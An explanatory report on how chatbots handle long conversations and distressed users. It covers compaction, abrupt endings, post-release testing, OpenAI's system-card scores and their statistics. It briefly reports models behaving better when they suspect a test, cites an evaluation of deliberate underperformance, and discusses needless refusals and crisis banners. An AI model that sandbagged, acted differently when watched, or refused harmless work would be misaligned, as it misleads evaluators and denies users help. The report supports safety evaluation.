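*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes compaction from a user's side. The writer had been playing a dark thriller with Claude in a single chat of more than 6,000 messages, which the app compacted at least six times. After each of the first four compactions, Claude received a summary and a note that it could read the full conversation in a stored file. After a later compaction, the file no longer contained the older part of the conversation. Claude could see only a brief summary and its own notes, and it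 filled one gap with a wrong guess.

When Claude tried to reread the chat with another tool, it reported a message that a safety classifier had flagged the conversation and that the content was hidden. The app had not notified the user. EshAlora suspects that the classifier mistook an innocent question for an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning.

This is one person's account, and part of it relies on Claude's description of what it could see. EshAlora couldn't establish whether the flag was connected to the missing file. The possibility is still worth testing, because a safety flag that hid the history of a conversation about suicide would also hide the warning signs from the model replying.

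Developers can protect the most important details by storing them separately from the summary. The software could save the user's disclosures word for word, with the date and the chatbot's response, and add them back to the conversation after each compaction. It could also store the current risk level outside the conversation. A tester could send the same ambiguous message just before and just after compaction to see whether the reply becomes less careful.

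### Continuity and user safety

Users who are attached to a companion chatbot may judge a reset by whether the companion still seems like itself. ANCHOR, a benchmark by Venkit and colleagues, measures this in 2,008 conversations with 27 personas and three memory configurations. Behnam and colleagues report that trajectory accuracy on the benchmark was 44.4% and that recall of the user's state was close to chance in every configuration.

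These results show poor continuity, but they aren't evidence about user safety. A companion that stayed jealous for a year would be continuous and harmful. If a companion became more cautious after its user mentioned suicide, it might seem less like itself but be much safer.

In ANCHOR's tests, companions could hardly recall how the user had been doing, whichever memory configuration they used. A developer who clears a long conversation therefore may not be able to rely on memory to preserve that information.

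### The harm of cutting someone off

Morrin warns against assuming that ending a conversation abruptly is harmless. A safety team might consider it cautious because a chatbot that has stopped replying can't say anything dangerous, but research associates premature or imposed endings in psychotherapy with poorer outcomes. People who call crisis lines often improve during the conversation, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement and any arrangements for aftercare.

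The comparison is limited because people who leave therapy early may already have been doing worse, and a chatbot isn't a therapist or a trained crisis worker. Morrin accepts that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, and proposes supervised experiments comparing different ways of disengaging. Until someone runs them, developers have better grounds for avoiding abrupt endings in a crisis than for adopting any exact rule about how to end the conversation.

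Continuing a conversation can also do harm. Allan Brooks's went on for weeks, giving ChatGPT more chances to confirm his discovery. An interruption in the first week might have upset him but spared him most of what followed. A few hours away from a chatbot may help someone who is losing sleep over it more than any improvement in its replies.

How a chatbot interrupts a conversation probably matters as much as whether it does. Bing's "I've reached my limit" would be terrible to read just after disclosing suicidal thoughts. Behnam and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which companion users described distress when a system's behaviour changed. Developers could reduce that distress by warning users before a reset, explaining what will no longer be in the chatbot's context, and letting them finish what they were saying.

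### Choosing an intervention

The recommendations below are based on simulated chats, work with coding agents and comparisons with human care, so developers should treat them as starting points for testing.

| Situation | What fits | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A new product whose behaviour in long chats is still unknown | A temporary hard cap, with an exception for people in crisis | Raising the cap without measuring the effect |
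| A long session with no warning signs | A suggested break | A forced ending |
| A long project in which the model is getting confused | An offered new chat, with a summary the user can correct | Compaction the user doesn't know about |
| A full context window | Compaction, with disclosures stored separately | Repeated summaries with no access to the original |
| A possible suicidal crisis | The same chat, with a safer model and visible crisis help | A cap, a forced new chat or an ended chat |
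| A belief that grows with each reply | A break, then a new chat that carries a note of the warning signs | A summary that states the belief as fact |
| Strong attachment to the chatbot | Breaks, and a daily limit announced well in advance | A sudden reset |
| Persistent abuse with no sign of danger | An ended chat, after attempts to redirect it | Closing the user's other chats |

Several of these situations can occur together. If someone is suicidal and also shares an elaborate delusion with the chatbot, the developer should address the crisis first and keep the chat open. A safer model can take over in the same conversation without adopting the delusion, and the developer can delay the new chat until the person has reached help.

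## Testing whether the fixes hold after release

After making the repairs, a developer still has to test whether they work together in the product people use. This testing has to continue after release because the product keeps changing. In mid-2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice within two months of launching it, then replaced it about six weeks after the second update. Any of those changes could have accidentally undone an earlier repair.

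### What a convincing check would look like

Testers should use the app itself, on an ordinary account with memory on, because a test of the model alone leaves out the classifiers and the stored notes. Some chats should run to hundreds of turns. Others should be spread over several weeks, because memories take time to build up and safety notes take time to expire. A developer can speed this up by setting the clock forward on a test account, but outside testers have to wait.

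Suppose a tester opens three accounts and, on day 12, uses each one to ask for help writing an advert to find a dog a new home. Anna mentioned suicidal thoughts on day 3 and has talked about cooking since. Ben has never mentioned anything worrying. Carla, a novelist, spent day 3 drafting a scene with a suicidal narrator. If Anna and Ben get the same cheerful advert, the product has failed to take Anna's earlier disclosure into account. If Carla gets questions about her safety, the product has wrongly attributed her narrator's suicidal thoughts to her.

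Carla's account matters because a chatbot that treated everyone as suicidal would never miss a crisis. The tester should therefore also count needless refusals, crisis banners, switches to another model and forced breaks. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, but measuring refusals and caveats would miss needless crisis banners.

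To compare versions, the tester has to rerun the old one alongside the new one with the same simulated users, grading rules and grader. The results should include the failure rates before and after the fix, which OpenAI left out when it announced its May 2026 improvements. Keeping some of the test conversations secret also helps.

### Simulated users that answer back

In OpenAI's earlier tests, the model received a fixed conversation and wrote one reply, which a grader checked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these as typically very long conversations containing bad replies from past models. These prefilling tests therefore measured whether a model could recover from another model's mistakes.

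OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a newer kind of test, in which a second model plays a realistic but adversarial user and responds to whatever the tested model writes. A grader checks every reply, and the score is the share of replies that follow OpenAI's policy. Separate tests cover self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, which here means signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI adopted this method partly because models were scoring close to the maximum on some older tests.

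These tests can catch cases where the model itself leads a conversation astray, but each model faces a different conversation. A model that agrees with a delusion at turn 3 will have a harder time at turn 20 than one that calms the user. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell why one model scored better.

The scores also don't show how the failures are distributed. A score of 90% could mean that one conversation in ten goes wrong throughout, or that every conversation contains a few bad replies. A score of 97% could be the average of a steady fall from 100% on the first reply to 94% on the last. OpenAI already grades every reply, so it could plot the score against the turn number with almost no extra work. That graph would reveal more about safeguard decay than any of the averages it publishes. The company also doesn't report how many conversations it runs or how long they are.

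The AI blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that the tests measure only whether the model broke a policy, not whether the reply helped or harmed the user. This is a fair criticism, because a model that withdrew from the user, like the one Judd and colleagues studied, could score very well.

### OpenAI's scores since GPT-5.1

The two tables show the share of replies that met OpenAI's policy. The Thinking models and GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length before answering, while the Instant models reply quickly. An arrow marks a score that is lower than the one in the row above, if both come from the same system card. Several of these drops are small enough to be due to chance.

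| Reasoning model | Test and date of card | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Fixed, Dec 2025 | 68.4% | 78.5% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Fixed, Dec 2025 | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Simulated user, Apr 2026 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Simulated user, Apr 2026 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Simulated user, Apr 2026 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
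| GPT-5.5 Thinking | Simulated user, Apr 2026 | 98.1% ↓ | 98.1% ↓ | 93.7% ↓ |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, second result | Simulated user, Jul 2026 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated user, Jul 2026 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% ↓ |

| Everyday model | Test and date of card | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Fixed, Dec 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
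| GPT-5.2 Instant | Fixed, Dec 2025 | 99.5% | 93.8% ↓ | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Simulated user, May 2026 | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Simulated user, May 2026 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Simulated user, May 2026 | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% ↓ |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Simulated user, May 2026 | 99.9% ↓ | 96.3% ↓ | 91.3% ↓ |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, second result | Simulated user, Aug 2026 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
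| GPT-5.5 Instant, second result | Simulated user, Aug 2026 | 99.6% | 96.5% ↓ | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | Simulated user, Aug 2026 | 98.1% ↓ | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | Simulated user, Aug 2026 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Simulated user, Aug 2026 | 98.1% ↓ | 96.1% ↓ | 90.1% ↓ |

The December figures come from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, the April figures from its card for GPT-5.5, the May figures from its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and the July figures from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

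GPT-5.1 was in some respects worse than the retrained GPT-5 of October 2025. OpenAI said at the time that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance. GPT-5.2 then made the largest gains in the tables, and mental health scores have mostly stayed high since.

Self-harm scores have been much less stable. Among the Instant models in the May card, they fell from 97.6% to 92.4% to 91.3% over two releases. The June update fixed most of that weakness, but its successor lost part of the fix. A new version of a model can lose an earlier fix even when the developer is watching for that.

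A more capable model isn't necessarily safer either. In July, GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI sells as a cheaper alternative to Sol, scored 94.7% on self-harm, about nine points higher than Sol.

The fall in August would also have been easy to miss, because it showed up only in the tests with simulated users. On the older kind of self-harm test, OpenAI scored the June version at 93.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 93.4%, which is nearly the same. This is good evidence for testing with users who respond, and for not relying on a single test.

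### When the same model gets two scores

GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 98.1% on mental health in April and 82.0% in July, so its failure rate rose more than ninefold, from 1.9% to 18.0%. OpenAI warns that figures for older models come from recent versions of them and "may vary slightly" from those in earlier cards, but a drop of 16.1 percentage points is more than slight.

OpenAI may have updated GPT-5.5 after its release and made it worse. If so, the fix failed in use, and readers learned about it only from a comparison column in another model's safety report. Or OpenAI may have made the test harder or the grader stricter, in which case the model may not have changed.

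The other figures don't show whether the test changed. All nine scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking are identical to three decimal places in the April and July cards. Results from tests with simulated users vary from run to run, so OpenAI probably copied those scores instead of running the models again. If the test became harder between the two cards, the July card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with models tested on an easier version.

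For the Instant models, a change in the test looks more likely than a decline in the models. Between the May and August cards, the self-harm score fell by 10.8 points for GPT-5.3 Instant and by 7.4 points for GPT-5.5 Instant. Both models deteriorating by similar amounts would be quite a coincidence. GPT-5.3 also went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in May to slightly behind it in August.

Changes in these scores over time reflect changes in the tests as much as changes in the models. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across system cards. It could make the scores comparable by numbering each version of a test and rerunning two or three retired models on each new version.

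### Comparing companies, and testing for teenagers

These scores cannot be used to rank ChatGPT against Claude or Gemini. For its self-harm results from December 2025, Anthropic used its own conversations and definition of an appropriate reply, so 91% on an Anthropic test is not comparable to 91% on an OpenAI test.

Thezvi proposes that every lab run every other lab's tests. One reader replied that the more organisations handle a test, the more likely it is to leak into training data and become useless. An independent group could make a leak less likely by holding the conversations itself and testing all the companies' models. VERA-MH shows that such a test can be cheap, although it would need to use longer conversations and cover more kinds of risk.

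OpenAI added separate tests for users under 18 in August 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol met the stricter teen policy in 98.7% of difficult self-harm cases, 92.1% of emotional-reliance cases and 80.8% of eating-disorder cases. The eating-disorder score rose from 63.5% for the June model, but nearly one case in five still broke the policy. Astra scored higher than Sol in all six areas tested.

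OpenAI ran the Astra tests with its under-18 protections on. In the real product, those protections depend on the company knowing or correctly guessing that the user is a teenager, so even a very good test score doesn't help a teenager whom the system classifies as an adult. An outside auditor could open an account, write the way a 15-year-old might, and measure how long ChatGPT takes to apply the stricter rules.

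### From difficult tests to ordinary use

OpenAI also measures replies to real users to estimate how often its models fail in everyday use. Some of these measurements come from A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a model. Before the GPT-5.1 launch, these measurements partly conflicted with the results of fixed tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed test of emotional reliance but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the real-user result.

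Both results could be right. The fixed test starts from conversations that have already gone badly, and these may be too rare to affect an average over all users. A model could improve for most people but get worse for the few at greatest risk, and the average would show only the improvement.

Rare failures are also hard to count. Suppose the old version gives one bad reply about self-harm in every 100,000 replies, and the new version gives three. If the developer collects 100,000 replies from each, there is about a 22% chance that the new version will give no more bad replies than the old one. With a million replies from each, the chance is close to zero.

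The August self-harm score fell, but real users in a trial received no more bad replies than before. OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error for the trial, and in 2025 it had described its A/B tests as relatively small, with wide error bars. The August result is reassuring only if the trial was large. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

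A third method, deployment simulation, reuses real conversations from before the release. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply, had Sol write a new one, and labelled the result automatically. It used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI used this to forecast that replies breaking its mental-health policy would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. On the difficult simulated-user test in the same card, the mental-health failure rate fell by 95%, from 18.0% to 0.9%. The relative improvement that users could expect was therefore less than half the improvement on the test.

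The 40% figure is uncertain. OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for checking many categories at once, so some apparent changes could be due to chance. Its automatic labels are also less reliable for rare behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* had estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A 0.02% rate of bad replies would be twice that, which suggests that the policy covers much more than those emergencies or that many labels are false alarms.

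Deployment simulation also can't detect a problem that builds up over many turns, because Sol wrote only the final reply and GPT-5.5 had written everything before it. If Sol tends to lead users gradually into a delusion over 100 turns, replacing one reply at a time won't reveal it.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to thezvi, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested in 22% of cases, up from 12–17% for earlier GPT models. Apollo was testing for deliberate underperformance rather than bad replies to distressed users, but a simulated user whose crisis seems too neat could raise the same suspicion. Replaying conversations with real users reduces this risk.

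### What 60 clean chats can prove

Suppose an auditor runs 60 long chats with a repaired chatbot and finds no failures. It would be natural to conclude that the fix works. But if the chatbot fails in a share *p* of such chats, independently, the chance of 60 clean ones is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

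(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true failure rate could be as high as about 4.9%, or nearly 500 failures in every 10,000 chats of this kind. Dividing 3 by the number of chats without a failure gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Long chats with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in the 60 chats would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

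Whether 60 chats are enough depends on how often the chatbot failed before the repair. If it failed in 10% of long chats, an unrepaired version would have only a 0.2% chance of getting through 60 without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence of improvement. If the earlier rate was 3%, that chance rises to 16%, and the auditor might credit a fix that did nothing. This is another reason to publish failure rates from before the repair.

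The calculation assumes 60 independent results. If the auditor wrote ten simulated users and ran each one six times, the six runs could turn out nearly the same. In the worst case, the test contains only ten independent results, and the limit rises to about 26%. Counting replies would be an even bigger mistake. Sixty chats of 100 turns contain 6,000 replies, but the 100 replies to one calm user aren't independent tests.

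Small samples probably affect OpenAI's results too. The share of bad replies in the emotional-reliance test rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, yet OpenAI reported that the change wasn't statistically significant. A difference that large would normally be significant with a few hundred independent replies from each model. OpenAI may have run few conversations, or the bad replies may have come mostly from one or two of them.

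Auditors can't easily solve this problem by sampling real chats. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To find 60 such users by random sampling, an auditor would have to review about 86,000 people's conversations.

### What real conversations have shown

A model's poor test score doesn't mean that a product built on it fails equally often. In the audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, the mental-health chatbot, the product failed far less often than its underlying models did on the test sets for suicide and self-injury. Some of that gap comes from the difficulty of the tests, and some from safeguards around the model that a test of the model alone leaves out.

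The auditors found no case in which someone at risk of suicide went without crisis resources, but they found three conversations that mentioned self-injury and didn't trigger the product's crisis response. That is 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, or 0.38% of those the automated judge flagged. A company could truthfully publish either figure. For users in trouble, a more useful rate would be failures as a share of all the people who needed help, but nobody can calculate that without knowing how many the judge missed.

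The auditors treat 0.38% as a minimum because clinicians reviewed what the judge had flagged and would usually not have seen dangers it missed. The separate random sample avoids this problem, and its 0.5% limit comes from the same approximation as before (3 ÷ 600). Ash is built for mental-health support and has its own classifiers, so its record can't substitute for ChatGPT's.

Tests can also miss delays in human review, because a test's grader is certain to read the finished transcript. The Pulitzer Center's investigation of OpenAI's human reviewers reported that a tiny team had to search through millions of messages and couldn't keep up, so some disturbing chats reached a person too late for anyone to help. A classifier could therefore do well in a test while the product still failed because the classifier's alert sat in a queue. A test of the whole product would have to measure both whether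 an alert occurred and how much time passed between the first warning sign and the response.

Human review at OpenAI also has a limited purpose. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible, but it means the company often won't know what happened to someone who stopped writing after a conversation about suicide. Bad replies are much easier to count through monitoring than people who came to harm.

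### What lawsuits can and can't show

Lawsuits often give the public its only detailed view of a conversation that went wrong, but they lag well behind changes to the product. Adam Raine died in April 2025, before OpenAI retrained GPT-5 for sensitive conversations and more than a year before it announced safety summaries. The public can learn from his parents' complaint what GPT-4o did, but not whether either repair works.

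To tell which repair a case tests, we need to know which model the person was using as well as when the harm occurred. The woman whose parents allege that ChatGPT persuaded her to taper her epilepsy medication died in February 2026, four months after the GPT-5 update, but she had been using GPT-4o, so her case doesn't show that the retraining of GPT-5 failed. It could be relevant to a different repair, OpenAI's routing of some sensitive conversations to safer models. If the harmful replies came after the routing began, a court might ask why the routing didn't protect her, or whether it was meant to cover medical advice.

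Lawsuits can come long after harm begins, so the absence of lawsuits over the newest models isn't evidence that they are safe. Raine's parents sued more than four months after his death, and he had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he died. A model released in September 2026 could be causing similar harm now without anyone having sued.

To show that a newer fix failed in a particular case, investigators would need the full conversation, the model version that produced each reply, and the contents of memory at the time. They would also need to know which classifiers fired, whether a safety summary existed, and what the product did in response. These records would show whether the model received a warning and failed to act on it, or never received one. The developer holds most of them, so a court order may be the only way for a family to get them.

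Investigators could then replay the conversation several times with the old and new models. If the old model usually repeats the harmful reply and the new one rarely does, the fix probably addresses that failure. If they didn't rerun the old model, they would probably overstate the improvement, for the reason Moore and colleagues found with GPT-4o. A developer would have to keep its retired models to allow these reruns, and ChatGPT's default model now changes every few months.

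A proven failure in a new model would show only that the fix is imperfect. To show that the fix didn't help, someone would have to compare how often people at similar risk received harmful replies with and without it. Developers often release features to some users before others. If OpenAI chose the first group at random and recorded the same outcomes in both groups, a staged release would provide that comparison without delaying the safeguard for anyone longer than usual.
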